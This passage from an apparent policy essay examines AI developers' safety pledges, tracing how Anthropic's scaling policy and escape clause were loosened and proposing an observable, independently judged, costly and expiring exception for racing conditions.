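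Legislation would avoid the problem, since companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with each other. It would also bind unwilling companies, and Amodei gives this as the main reason to prefer it.

### Vague excuses and strict promises

The history of Anthropic's policy is the best available argument for strict promises. Its escape clause at first applied only in an extreme emergency. Anthropic then widened it to cover any developer on track to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and later dropped the pledge, which made the clause unnecessary. These changes took less than two and a half years, and by the company's own account no rival had yet forced it to act.

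Anthropic also loosened its commitments in smaller ways. In 2024, it found that it had completed one set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. In May 2025, the month it first activated a stricter set of safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that threshold with a higher one.

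Anthropic had a reason for each change and published every one of them. It had also been working on version 3.0 for about a year, so the timing does not prove that it removed the lower threshold to escape its consequences. But commitments can weaken gradually without bad faith. A company sees the burden of a safeguard most clearly just before it has to comply, and at that point it can nearly always find a sensible argument for a small change. A promise without exceptions would have forced Anthropic to keep its word or visibly break it.

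The argument for tolerance is that Anthropic would probably have broken a strict promise. If Williams and Freund were right that the company was unlikely to pause, it would have broken the pledge when the danger was greatest. People might then have stopped trusting its other promises too, including those it could keep, just as the strict grim trigger ends cooperation in ordinary rounds after a defection in a large one.

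Strictness can also weaken enforcement by making the evidence it depends on less reliable. In the theory of upper cutoffs, both players see the stake, but an AI developer runs the tests that show whether its own model has reached a dangerous level. The harsher the consequence of reaching that level, the more the developer gains by finding that its model has not. A strict promise may therefore lead to reassuring reports instead of pauses. This objection is strong as long as companies test their own models, but it would be much weaker if outsiders tested them.

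Neither argument supports the vague exceptions that developers have now. Unlike strict promises, these exceptions can expand to cover more cases. Because nobody knows when they apply, they also do little to preserve trust once a company uses them.

### What a usable cutoff would need

A better exception would start with a trigger that everyone can observe. Developers could argue over whether a rival is behaving recklessly, but an outsider can check whether it has deployed, without specified safeguards, a model that passes a specified test. The test should compare models with a fixed baseline, as OpenAI does with the tools of 2021, so that each release doesn't make the next one look harmless. Developers would have to name the test in advance and replace it as models improve, preferably on a fixed schedule rather than when a developer is about to fail it.

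Someone other than the company that benefits should decide whether the trigger has been met. An evaluator embedded in both companies could do this if it were allowed to give each a yes-or-no answer about the other. A government agency would have more authority and could force an unwilling rival to be tested. It could also act as an intermediary, so that the companies would not risk breaking antitrust law by negotiating with each other. But a government that believes "whoever wins AI wins" may approve every request.

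A developer should also lose something by using the exception. Anthropic's 2024 clause required the effort of lobbying for regulation, but that would have been little burden for a company that already wanted regulation. As with tariffs, the loss has to be large enough to discourage false claims but no larger than what the agreement is worth to the developer. Suppose a developer gains $100 million by dropping a safeguard in normal conditions and $500 million when a reckless rival threatens its market, and that staying in the agreement is worth $300 million to it. The loss should then be between $100 million and $300 million.

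A compulsory delay would be easy to check, but it would give an advantage to the reckless rival that set off the exception. Requiring a payment into safety research that all complying developers can use would avoid this and return part of the cost to those who kept their promises.

The exception also needs to expire. For example, it could lapse after six months unless the judge renewed it. When it lapsed, the developer would restore its safeguards and return to the agreement in good standing. The exception should therefore cover only steps the developer can reverse, such as using a model internally or offering a service it can switch off. It should not cover releasing a model's files for anyone to download, because the developer cannot take them back.
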